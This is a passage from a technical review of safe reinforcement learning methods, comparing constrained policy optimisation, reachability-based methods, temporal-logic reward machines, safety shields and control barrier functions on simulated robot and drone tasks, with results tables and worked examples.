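CPO behaved much as expected from the corridor example. On Point Goal, 86% of its episodes were free of violations, but its safe reward was −1.3. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so a negative return means it did worse than standing still. In Wagner and colleagues' videos of the Car Goal task, CPO's robot avoided the part of the floor where the goals and hazards are. Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the direction in which reward rises fastest. On Car Circle, most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60 to 70 degrees, while CPO's were largely at 90 degrees or more, which left reward unchanged or reduced it.

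SB-TRPO's advantage over Lagrangian PPO on Point Goal was mainly in safety, with a safety probability of 68% against 47%. Their safe rewards, 1.6 and 1.3, were too close to rank the two algorithms, given how much the rewards varied between seeds. No algorithm came near perfect safety on the four Push and Goal tasks. The best safety probabilities on these tasks were between 84% and 93%, and the algorithms that achieved them had negative safe reward.

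SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, which is within the usual benchmark budget of 25. But about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had about 56 units of cost each.

Wagner and colleagues say that their method always has either the highest safe reward among methods that are safe at least half the time or the best safety among methods with positive safe reward. The 50% threshold affects this ranking because it excludes FOCOPS on Point Goal, where FOCOPS had a higher safe reward of 2.2 but was safe in only 34% of episodes.

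The set-up also favours SB-TRPO somewhat. Its β of 0.75 was chosen after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9 on the benchmark, while the competitors ran with the default settings of a library whose companion benchmark uses a budget of 25. The test included no unconstrained algorithm, so it does not measure the full loss of return caused by the safety constraints. For scale, SB-TRPO's average return on Point Goal was 2.4, while unconstrained PPO's was 26.3 on the easier version in Ji and colleagues' tests.

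### How steep the trade-off is

Raising β makes SB-TRPO safer but lowers its reward, along what Wagner and colleagues describe as a nearly straight line. Their results with a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward and cost, suggest that the method is sensitive to β, although they conclude that it is not overly so. On Point Goal, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 with a critic increased the safety probability from 51% to 69% and cut safe reward from 5.0 to 1.7. On Car Goal, the same change increased the safety probability from 40% to 62% and cut safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Gaining 18 to 22 percentage points of safety on these tasks therefore meant losing roughly two thirds of the safe reward, even though safe reward already excludes everything earned in unsafe episodes.

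The main results come from the version without a critic, which estimates returns directly from complete episodes. Its updates took about a thirtieth of the time.

Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the competitors a budget of 15 on four tasks. The table shows three of them, with safety probability first and safe reward second. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only policies within budget.

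| Algorithm | Budget | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 0 | 99%, 0.96 | 77%, −1.2 | 86%, −1.3 | 99%, −3.8 |
| CPO | 15 | 54%, 8.3 | 61%, 0.24 | 69%, 0.29 | 0.1%, 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 97%, 0.54 | 83%, −1.4 | 88%, −2.2 | 97%, −18 |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 69%, 11 | 58%, 0.48 | 66%, 1.2 | 0.9%, 0.05 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0 | 81%, 11 | 78%, −0.49 | 79%, 0.09 | 33%, 1.3 |
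| Lagrangian TRPO | 15 | 44%, 6.8 | 64%, 0.29 | 82%, −0.18 | 0%, 0 |

The paper presents these runs as evidence that a positive budget greatly reduces safety and, on the easier tasks, adds little reward. The Swimmer results fit this interpretation well. An agent can swim slightly too fast for a few steps in every episode and stay within a budget of 15, and with that budget almost no episode was free of violations.

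Car Circle is an exception, as the safe reward there rose from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO, as one would expect if a looser budget lets them out of recovery. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a budget of 15 came close to SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. A positive budget can therefore be a useful training setting even for a designer who wants zero violations, but it is difficult to choose. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs a budget of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the speed and circle tasks.

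### Constraints that apply to every state

Several algorithms replace the total cost of an episode with a quantity that has a meaning at each state.

State-wise constrained policy optimization, which Weiye Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the trust region of CPO but limits the expected *largest* cost at any step of an episode. To express this maximum as a sum, it includes the largest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which a new cost exceeds it. If costs are 0 or 1, the first violation counts as 1 and later ones as 0, so the expected total is the probability that an episode contains a violation. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows at most one unsafe episode in twenty on average. A limit of zero is equivalent to a cost budget of zero, and just as hard to reach from a policy that sometimes fails.

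Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL; Yu et al., 2022) uses the reachability value V(s), the worst violation on the path from state s. The agent learns V from experience with the discounted Bellman equation. It maximises return subject to V(s) ≤ 0 in feasible states and minimises the worst violation in infeasible ones.

RCRL is still a Lagrangian method, but each state has its own multiplier. This removes one of the problems with a zero budget, because V(s) is negative wherever the agent has a safety margin, so the multiplier can fall as well as rise. For the braking car in the earlier example, the multiplier falls at 12 metres from the wall, where V is −2, and rises until it reaches a cap at 8 metres, where V is +2.

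RCRL assumes that the environment is deterministic. In Drone2D, where the worst-case feasible set is empty, its constraint would apply nowhere. RESPO (Ganai et al., 2023) handles randomness by estimating the probability p(s) of a future violation, which is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise the average of p over the possible next states. The algorithm gives more weight to reward where p is low and to reducing cumulative cost where p is high. With a discount on distant violations, p would be tiny in the middle of Drone2D's corridor and substantial at 0.3 units from a circle.

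### Tests of RCRL and RESPO in 2026

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) reran both methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, with five seeds each. RAC is the algorithm that implements RCRL, CAL is a recent Lagrangian method, and SSM is the paper's own method. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit.

| Algorithm | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost |
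| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| SSM | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

RAC's average of 391.7 comes almost entirely from two of its five runs, which broke the limit at almost every step of their 1,000-step episodes. The other three must have been close to zero, so RAC's weakness on this task is unreliable training. RESPO was consistent but never reached zero, and it trained for ten times as many steps as the others.

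SSM solves the same reachability problem as RCRL with a different kind of policy. Most algorithms draw actions from a bell curve around a learned average. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, turning left and turning right may both be safe, but a bell curve that covers both is centred on going straight. SSM uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and refines it in five small steps, so it can learn to go left on some runs and right on others. In states that SSM classifies as feasible, training pushes the policy towards higher-reward actions among those classified as safe. In other states, training pushes the policy towards actions that make the worst violation smaller.

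These results do not show whether the diffusion policy or the update rule produced the improvement. In a separate comparison on a navigation task, Li and colleagues trained both kinds of policy under an ordinary cost budget, and the diffusion policy earned more reward and incurred less cost.

SSM also depends on the accuracy of its learned value. Li and colleagues prove that if the error is at most ε, the algorithm misclassifies an infeasible state as feasible only when the true value is between 0 and ε. Requiring a value below −ε would prevent these errors, but ε is unknown while the network is still learning, and their experiments use a threshold of zero. In a simulated quadrotor task, checking 32 candidate actions instead of 8 when estimating the value removed all observed violations but left the drone further from its target.

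*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) reports a worse result for both older methods. Its own method splits control between a regular controller, which works on the task, and an emergency controller, which tries to keep the system in the safe set for as long as possible. Over many steps, the probability of having stayed safe is multiplied by a roughly constant factor Λ at each step. With Λ = 0.999, an agent has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation, and it can stay safe forever only if Λ = 1.

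The emergency controller learns to maximise Λ, assuming that the regular controller picks the worst action for safety. The regular controller then learns the task in a modified model that describes how the system moves given that it stays safe. Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's estimates converge in finite models where the agent can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set. If every state has an emergency action that is certain to be safe, the final policy never leaves the safe set. This guarantee does not apply during training or to a policy whose training stopped early.

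Three methods were compared over 100 seeds on a 5-by-5 grid and a simplified Safety-Gymnasium goal task. The proposed method had a violation probability of exactly zero, while the other two, RCRL and RESPO, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

This is weak evidence about continuous control. The two models have 23 and 170 states, and both include an action called Shield that blocks any move into an unsafe state, so the test mainly measures whether an algorithm learns to keep choosing Shield. The convergence theorem also doesn't cover the goal task, because the task's safe states are not all reachable from one another. Li and colleagues tested RCRL and RESPO on simulated robots without such an action, so their results are better evidence of how those two algorithms perform.

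### One value for the task and for safety

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) dispenses with both multipliers and budgets. It combines the two objectives in a single value. Without the adversarial disturbances that the paper also includes, the equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·min{ r, K·g(s) } + γ·min{ r + E[V(s′)], K·S(s, a) }

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the highest Q in the next state, and g(s) is a safety margin, positive in safe states. S(s, a) is the smallest margin on the path ahead under the current policy, with the usual discounting. The designer chooses the scale factor K. Because of the minimum, an action that leads to a violation has a low value even if it brings a large reward.

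The cap can also get in the way of safe behaviour. If an action is safe with a margin of 0.1 and K is 10, any task value above 1 is cut down to 1, and the agent starts to prefer larger margins to more reward. For finite problems the paper proves convergence to the best safe policy, under assumptions about the learned safety values, if K is at least

(2 − γ)·r_max / ( (1 − γ)·δ )

where δ is the smallest margin that the safe policies keep. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If the safe policies come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite K satisfies the condition.

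In an exact calculation for a simple braking problem, the method found the best safe policy with K = 20,000. Its return averaged 0.54 below that policy's with K = 10,000 and 5.6 below with K = 1,000. A much simpler method, which learns the task and the safety values separately and then forbids unsafe actions, fell 0.30 short of the best safe policy's return. None of these policies violated the constraint, so K affected only reward.

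The version for neural networks, JointSAC, was tested on 11 tasks in which a simulated robot must not fall or exceed a speed limit while an adversary pushes its body. The table shows return and then cost per episode on four of these tasks, averaged over five seeds with 300 test episodes each.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, no falls | 3,267, 0.03 | 1,170, 0.00 | 1,074, 0.97 | 755, 0.40 |
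| Walker, no falls | 2,870, 0.00 | 973, 0.00 | 3,963, 0.25 | 701, 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit (first version) | 1,783, 0.00 | 986, 0.01 | 2,214, 152.87 | 2,256, 0.15 |
| Walker, speed limit (second version) | 2,057, 0.02 | 576, 0.21 | 1,178, 1.52 | 433, 0.60 |

JointSAC's cost never exceeded 0.03, so at most about 3% of episodes contained a violation. It did not always have the highest return, but on every task the algorithms with clearly higher returns also had higher costs. The spread between seeds shows that almost all of Lagrangian PPO's 152.87 must come from one of its five runs.

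Two features of the test help JointSAC. For each task, the researchers set K to the largest value, between 200 and 1,200, that caused neither violations nor unstable training. JointSAC also learns from a continuous margin that measures how close the robot is to falling or speeding, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods usually learn only from costs that appear after the robot breaks the rule.

### Why violations remain

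The results closest to zero violations all come from tasks about speed, balance or staying inside a boundary. Older methods can also do well on these tasks. CPO, for example, had a safety probability of 99% or more on both of Wagner and colleagues' speed-limit tasks. Scattered obstacles are harder to avoid, and Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals. The cost on the Goal and Push tasks is binary, so the learner gets the same signal whether it narrowly misses an obstacle or stays far away from it. A robot that runs too fast, by contrast, can observe its own speed and gets a cost at every step until it slows down.

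Their other explanation is noise in the estimated gradients. Each SB-TRPO update uses 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, 82% of these batches contain none. The estimated cost gradient is then zero, so μ is zero too, and the algorithm takes a full step towards reward with no correction for cost. This may be why policies on Car Circle sometimes reached almost zero cost and then became unsafe again for a while. Wagner and colleagues attribute these relapses to the update rule, which ignores how far a safe policy is from an unsafe one.

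On Point Goal, an average batch contains about six unsafe episodes, so a shortage of violations cannot explain the 68%. More training might help. On another task, where the robot presses buttons, reward and safety were both still improving in a run more than twice as long.

Wagner and colleagues' measurements may also understate safety. They come from the last 50 training episodes, when the policy still chose its actions at random around a learned average, so a robot passing close to a hazard can touch it by chance. Gronauer switched this randomness off before scoring. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot is running, because every algorithm they compared fell short on the harder tasks.

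## Simulation experiments with limits on time in unsafe zones

The longest run of unsafe steps shows whether a drone keeps to a limit on consecutive steps in an unsafe zone. This cannot be determined from average cost or safety probability.

### Measuring the longest run

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* measures safety during training with a score called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, it divides the longest run of steps with a cost by the episode's length. It then takes the largest of these fractions in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects before updating its policy. The score for a third of training is the average of these largest fractions over the worst 10% of batches in that third.

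The paper illustrates the idea with two paths that have similar total costs but whose longest runs in the unsafe zone are 8 and 3 steps. Suppose both paths last 50 steps and spend 9 of them in the zone. The first stays for 8 steps and later returns for 1, while the second makes three visits of 3 steps. The longest run is 8/50 = 0.16 of the first path and 3/50 = 0.06 of the second. Only the second path satisfies a limit of 3 consecutive steps.

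The fraction of an episode's steps spent in the unsafe zone does not translate directly into a limit in steps, because it depends on the episode's length. A run of 3 unsafe steps gives a fraction of 0.06 in a 50-step episode, 0.003 in a 1,000-step episode, and 0.75 if the robot falls over and ends the episode after 4 steps. The fraction also ignores the gaps between visits, so it cannot be used to check a limit on unsafe steps within a time window.

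The experiments compared five algorithms on seven tasks, with three seeds each. Two are *on-policy* and learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. The other three are *off-policy* and reuse stored experience. All three are variants of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. SAC-LB replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a smooth barrier function, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The table shows EMCC in the first, middle and last third of training on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

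| Algorithm | Type | Hopper with speed limit | Point Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagrangian TRPO | On-policy | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 |
| CPO | On-policy | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 |
| Lagrangian SAC | Off-policy | 0.61, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.10 |
| SAC-LB | Off-policy | 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 | 0.11, 0.07, 0.12 |
| WCSAC | Off-policy | 0.69, 0.42, 0.54 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.34 |

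The paper concludes that the longest runs become shorter over training for on-policy algorithms, while off-policy algorithms show no clear trend and sometimes get worse. The hopper results fit this conclusion well, but neither on-policy algorithm improved on Point Goal. Lagrangian SAC scored high on the hopper because it had not learned to obey the speed limit. Its final policy had a cost of 265 against a budget of 25.

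Differences in batch size also complicate comparisons between the on-policy and off-policy algorithms. The on-policy algorithms collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy ones collected one, and the maximum over several episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode. Suppose two agents behave identically, spending one episode in 100 entirely inside the zone and the rest outside. The worst 10% of batches would average 0.1 with one episode per batch and about 0.96 with ten.

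One comparison holds despite this objection. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small navigation task that the paper introduces, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but different EMCC values. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or 10 and 25 steps of a 50-step episode. CPO had the shorter runs even though the larger batches put it at a disadvantage.

An agent that ignores the rule can also get a low score. On the second-hardest level, Lagrangian TRPO learned to drive straight through the forbidden circle in about 9 steps. Its late EMCC of 0.18 (9/50) was the lowest of the five. The paper recommends reading the score together with the total cost, which was above the budget of 5.

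### Limits on staying and deadlines for arriving

None of these algorithms received the length of a run as a training signal. Few published experiments appear to train an agent under an explicit limit on time in an unsafe zone. Rodríguez and colleagues, for example, use Drone2D's five-step rule to explain why some specifications are impossible to satisfy, not to compare trained agents.

Most experiments with temporal rules require an agent to reach places on time, rather than limit its time in unsafe zones. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021), a simulated drone monitors an area while completing pick-ups and deliveries that arrive periodically. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), a drone must reach a worksite within 50 steps, keep returning to other places and avoid obstacles.

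In signal temporal logic, a deadline for arriving has the form F[0,t] (at the goal), where F means "eventually". A limit of k consecutive steps in a zone has the form

G F[0,k] (outside the zone)

At every step, the drone must either be outside the unsafe zone or leave it within the next k steps. The agent has to meet an arrival deadline once, and it can work out the time left from the current time. The limit on staying in the zone restarts with each visit, so the agent also needs to know when the current visit began.

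Two of the experiments below use constraints similar to a limit on time in an unsafe zone. One requires a robot to come back from a region within 30 steps, and the other limits how long a robot may stay away from a charger.

### Learning to return within 30 steps

Bozkurt and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In each task, the rule concerns one horizontal position, x, rescaled so that the same numbers fit every robot. The agent must first reach a position above 3 and later one below −3, and it must never leave the range from −6 to 6. The full version of the rule also requires the agent to be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps whenever it is in either target region. The target regions are goals, but the same formula would also limit time in a hazardous region.

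Their reward machine starts a timer whenever the agent becomes obliged to return, and divides the reward between that timer and a monitor for later departures. In a simplified version of their worked example, the agent receives 0.1 per step while it is where it should be. At the first step away, half of this is assigned to a new timer and temporarily withheld, so the reward falls to 0.05. At the second step away, the monitor's share is halved again and the reward falls to 0.025. If the agent returns on time, the reward goes back up to 0.1. If it returns too late for the first timer, that timer's half is lost for the rest of the run.

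The agent therefore has a reason to leave early and a stronger reason to leave on time. But the repeated halving weakens the signal over time. After a permitted stay of ten steps, the monitor holds only 1/1,024 of the reward, so the agent can lose at most about 0.1% of the reward for a later overstay. This weakness did not matter in the tested tasks, perhaps because they need only two short visits.

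The agent's memory is a list of up to 50 timers, added to its ordinary observations. The general method needs a list because a formula can create many obligations of different kinds. For this rule, one counter for the oldest unmet obligation would be enough.

The competing agents used the robustness score as their reward at each step. They received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, or used a recurrent network to summarise the past. Without the 30-step rule, the agents with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and the competing agents matched them on only one of the five tasks. With the rule, the competing agents did substantially worse, while those with reward machines stayed at or near 100%. The results are averages over five seeds after 400,000 training steps.

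This comparison changes the memory and the reward together, so it does not show which of them helped. It also supports the accompanying theorem less than it seems to. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the rule with probability one. But the agent receives no reward while a timer is running, so any agent that visits a target region has a return below 1, even if it comes back on time. The theorem therefore cannot be used to show that a successful policy on these tasks satisfies the rule.

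### Enforcing regular returns during training

The methods described so far let the agent break the temporal rule while it learns. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) instead enforces the rule from the first episode, using a filter that corrects the agent's actions. The reward covers only the task.

The filter calculates how much time the robot can spare before it has to head for its next target:

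b = time left − (worst-case distance) / (robot's top speed − strongest disturbance)

Suppose a robot can move 1 metre per step and a disturbance can push it back by up to 0.2 metres per step. It has 40 steps left to reach a charger that is 10 metres away and can move 0.1 metres per step. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 10 + 0.1·40 = 14 metres at 0.8 metres per step. This takes 17.5 steps, which leaves b = 22.5 steps to spare. While b is large, the robot can do what its policy proposes. As b approaches zero, the filter adds the smallest correction that keeps b from falling too fast. If there are several targets, the filter also finds a feasible order for reaching them and uses the smallest b.

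The method assumes that the robot has no momentum and can immediately move in any direction. It requires the targets' current positions and velocities, and known limits on their speeds and on the disturbance, but not the targets' future movements. Training episodes must start from states in which the robot can still meet every deadline.

In the first test, the robot earned reward for monitoring a goal region and had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps. This rule limits how many consecutive steps the robot can spend away from the chargers, so it has the same G F form as a limit on time in an unsafe zone. Over all of training, the robot met the rule in 99.56% of cases.

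The second test required the robot to reach two randomly moving targets within set time windows, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. The satisfaction rate for these requirements was 95.2%. In both tests, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one. The loss was greater in the second test because the robot had to spend more of each episode travelling.

In most failures, the robot arrived late. When the robot cannot satisfy the filter's condition within its speed limit, the filter relaxes the condition by an amount ε. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the resulting delay is at most ε/γ steps, where γ is a setting of the filter, not a discount factor. This bound does not give a maximum delay in advance, because ε depends on how much the filter has to relax the condition. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures to the speed limit, although the formula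 for b already allows for that limit.

An engineer could use the same calculation for an unsafe zone by replacing the charger with the nearest exit. It would not work in Drone2D as printed, because the strongest gust exceeds the drone's own movement, which makes the divisor negative.

### Tasks about arriving on time

*TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization; Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) first chooses exact times for the parts of a task. If a robot has to visit A and B at some point in the first 160 steps, the algorithm might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. A policy then learns to follow such schedules. The algorithm uses the policy's estimates of future reward to find promising schedules, and mixes these with random ones and with the best from earlier training.

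The agent's memory consists of the current time, its progress through the schedule and a flag for each avoidance rule showing whether the agent has broken it. The agent gets reward for being close to the current target, for completing each target and for completing the whole task. It loses reward once it has broken an avoidance rule. At the end, it also receives the robustness score.

Meng and colleagues tested ten formulas in each of five environments. Their full method, TGPO, succeeded in 86% of attempts with a simulated quadrotor and 62% with a four-legged robot, while most competing methods stayed below 10% on both. On the simplest system, a point moving in a plane, a method that stores the whole path succeeded in 84% of attempts, close to TGPO's 88%. The competing methods could keep the best of ten attempts at each task, whereas TGPO had only one.

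Another experiment on the simplest system varied the reward and the memory separately. The table shows average success over ten formulas and seven seeds.

| Memory | Reward | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and flags | Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Time and flags | Robustness and penalty for broken avoidance rules | 46.9% |
| Time and flags | The same, plus closeness to the target | 84.6% |
| Time only | The same, plus closeness to the target | 47.5% |
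| None | The same, plus closeness to the target | 11.4% |
| Full memory | All terms | 89.0% |

An agent with a good memory but only a robustness reward did as badly as one with a good reward and no memory. This is clearer evidence of how memory and reward each affect performance than the reward-machine comparison, which changed both at once.

In all these tasks, the robot must reach places, stay in them or always avoid them. Meng and colleagues exclude formulas of the form G F, which also excludes the limit on consecutive steps in a zone. They note that such formulas could be included by scheduling a separate time for each step that the rule covers. A rule that applies throughout a 100-step episode would need about 100 scheduled times, but they tested the method with only five scheduled times.

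Jagabathula and colleagues, whose agent remembers only the current time, base its reward on their tube of permitted positions. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is proportional to

r(t) − |x − c(t)|

This value is highest at the centre, zero at the edge and increasingly negative outside, so it indicates at every step which way the agent should move. Training took between 15 minutes and an hour for each of three systems: a wheeled robot, a spacecraft and a cart that swings up a pole. The paper shows paths that complete the tasks but gives no success rates.

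The cart briefly left its tube between seconds 10 and 12, when it was supposed to be in a target region. The reward may have contributed. For the cart, the tube is a box, and the reward adds up the margins in each dimension. Margins of 0.5 in the pole's angle and −0.2 in the cart's position sum to 0.3 if weighted equally, so the agent can earn a positive reward outside the tube. Using the smallest margin instead of the sum would make the reward negative there. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart's smooth return as an advantage over controllers that fail completely at the boundary, but acknowledge that a brief exit could cause a collision where safety is critical.

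Beirami and Islam tested their rule for the simulated F-16's airspeed in the final seconds of a run. In the hardest condition, with sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target, the unfiltered policy met the rule in 60% of 20 runs. A filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change raised this to 75%. A second filter predicts the airspeed, widens the prediction to allow for past errors and picks the throttle setting with the best worst-case robustness. With this filter, the policy met the rule in 95% of runs, but with only 20 runs per filter, the difference between 15 and 19 successes could easily be chance.

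### Choosing between a counter and a robustness reward

A robustness reward depends on distance, so it can show how narrow a violation was. But the score of a whole flight usually depends on a single step. In the earlier seven-step flight, the drone is 0.2 units inside the zone at the third step and 0.1 at the fifth, and its score of −0.1 under the five-step rule comes from the fifth step. If the drone were only 0.15 units inside at the third step, the score would stay the same. The gradient is zero for every step except the fifth, although leaving the zone at the third step would also correct the violation.

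Bozkurt and colleagues point out that maximising average robustness can also favour the wrong policy. A policy that scores 0.1 on every flight always obeys the rule. Another that scores 1 on half of its flights and −0.2 on the rest breaks the rule half the time but has a higher average, 0.4.

Adding a counter to the state lets the cost match the rule exactly. For the five-step rule, the environment can assign a cost of 1 to each forbidden combination of position and counter, so the total cost is zero if and only if the flight obeys the rule. But this cost is binary, so the agent gets no warning near a circle until it has broken the rule often enough to learn which combinations are dangerous.

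A designer can keep the counter and its exact cost and add a shaping potential that depends on both the counter and the distance to the circle. The potential gives the agent a direction to move in and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, provided that it is zero where episodes terminate. Bozkurt and colleagues' results support a similar combination, since their timers were enough for learning the rule and the distance information mainly added a margin. When they replaced the gradual transitions in their reward machine with exact ones, the satisfaction rate hardly changed, but the agents usually kept smaller margins.

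Extra memory need not slow learning much, even for long windows. In their bandit setting, Hosseini and colleagues prove a regret bound that, for many window rules, is the sum of a term proportional to the window's length w and a term that does not depend on w. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with w, but the agent knows how its actions change the history, so it does not have to learn about each history separately.

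A filter can also use the counter. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) add such a memory to the state and train a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The task policy may act only if the backup policy could then keep this probability below a threshold. To limit the total risk to 1% over a 1,000-step episode, they would set the threshold at one in 100,000 for each step. With a learned model, the guarantee depends on how accurately the agent can estimate probabilities that small.

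## Safety filters proved correct for a given system

Testing cannot rule out collisions. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to steer a particle past obstacles to a target. The five best completed 100 random trials without a collision. A verifier, a program that searches a network's whole range of inputs for one that produces a forbidden action, then found such inputs for all five. When the researchers measured the agents again, collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of runs, even the worst agent had a better than even chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

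A proof covers every starting state and every disturbance in a stated range, including those never tested. But it applies to a model, so it ensures that the real machine is safe only if the equations describe that machine, the disturbances stay within the assumed bound, and the rule expresses what the designer wants.

The last of these is easy to get wrong. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method with an agent on a line that must never go below zero. Each step adds the action a to the agent's position x. The rule given is that if x is below 1, a must be at least −1. At x = 0.5, an action of −0.8 obeys this rule but takes the agent to −0.3. A filter correctly proved to enforce the rule would still allow that action, because the rule should have been a ≥ −x. Kim and colleagues describe the example as highly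 simplified, and their real rules are more careful. Similarly, a filter built from Drone2D's misprinted formula for the unsafe zone would never intervene.

### A filter and its proof in the Drone2D corridor

The corridor between Drone2D's obstacles lies between x = 9 and x = 12 at its narrowest. Suppose that gusts are at most 0.3 units per axis, as in the alternative reading of the wind, and that the drone has to act before it feels the next gust. The designer picks a safe set, here all positions with x between 9.1 and 11.9. At each step, the filter then does the following:

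1. The policy proposes an action. At x = 11.4 it proposes a push of 1 to the right, which would move the drone to 11.9 in still air.
2. The filter adds the worst gust, which gives 12.2. This is outside the safe set and could be inside a circle.
3. The filter finds the nearest action that keeps even the worst case at or below 11.9. The drone may go no further than 11.6 before the gust, so the push has to be 0.4. The vertical part of the action stays the same.

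The proof must show that step 3 always has an answer. Before the gust, the drone must be between 9.4 and 11.6. This range is at most 0.3 units from any point in the safe set, and the drone can move 0.5, so it can always reach it. The gust then leaves the drone between 9.1 and 11.9, which is still in the safe set, so the same argument applies to the next step. The drone therefore never enters a circle, whatever action the policy outputs.

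With gusts of 0.6, the range shrinks to between 9.7 and 11.3. A drone at 11.9 can only get back to 11.4, so the proof fails.

This safe set is easy to check but too small to be useful, because a drone confined to the strip cannot reach a goal outside it. Much of the work on provable filters is about finding larger sets that can still be proved safe.

### The control barrier condition

For machines with momentum, engineers often describe the safe set with a *control barrier function* B(s). It is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

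dB/dt ≥ −α·B

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under that action and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin B may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. It can never fall below B₀·exp(−α·t), where B₀ is its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

For the braking car, a suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop, B = d − v²/(2b). If u is the car's acceleration and b is 5 m/s², the rate of change is

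dB/dt = −v·(1 + u/5)

At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, B is 2. With α = 1 per second, the condition is −10·(1 + u/5) ≥ −2, so u must be −4 or lower. If the policy proposes coasting, the filter brakes at 4 m/s². With α = 5, the filter would still allow coasting here, and would brake later and harder.

When B reaches zero, the condition requires u ≤ −5, which is exactly full braking, so the brakes can always satisfy it from inside the safe set. The plain distance d would not work as a barrier function because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes cannot change instantly. At 10 m/s and α = 1, no action would satisfy the condition within 10 metres of the wall.

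If the dynamics depend linearly on the action, a simple formula gives the nearest permitted action. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues uses the same kind of projection but, unlike a valid barrier function, doesn't account for stopping distance. Finding a valid barrier function is the hard part, especially with many state variables and limited motors.

### Building a shield from logical rules

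A designer can also write the safety rules in temporal logic and have software construct the filter, called a shield. The software treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, an adversary picks the values that the controller cannot choose, such as sensor readings or wind, and the controller responds with an action. The specification is *realizable* if the controller can keep the rules whatever the adversary picks, and the software can then build the shield from the controller's responses.

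Rodríguez and colleagues give a small example of an unrealizable specification. At each step, the adversary picks a whole number x and the controller picks a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. If the adversary plays 1 and then 2, the controller's second y must be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2, and none exists. If the variables were real numbers, the controller could satisfy both rules by playing 1.5 at every step.

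Ordinary temporal logic handles only true-or-false variables, but an extension called LTL modulo theories also allows inequalities between real numbers. One method replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula listing the combinations that the controller can achieve. This list depends on the type of number. When x = 2, it includes "y > 1 and y < 2" for real numbers but not for whole numbers. Standard software can then solve the resulting game.

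Kim and colleagues use this approach for a wheeled robot that has to reach a target in an unfamiliar space. The robot has 23 distance readings, about 15 degrees apart, and at each step it turns and then moves forwards or backwards. One set of rules prevents collisions. The robot may not turn right if certain readings are below thresholds calculated from its shape and its largest turn. The shield also works out which readings will lie in the robot's path after the turn, and uses those readings to limit how far the robot moves.

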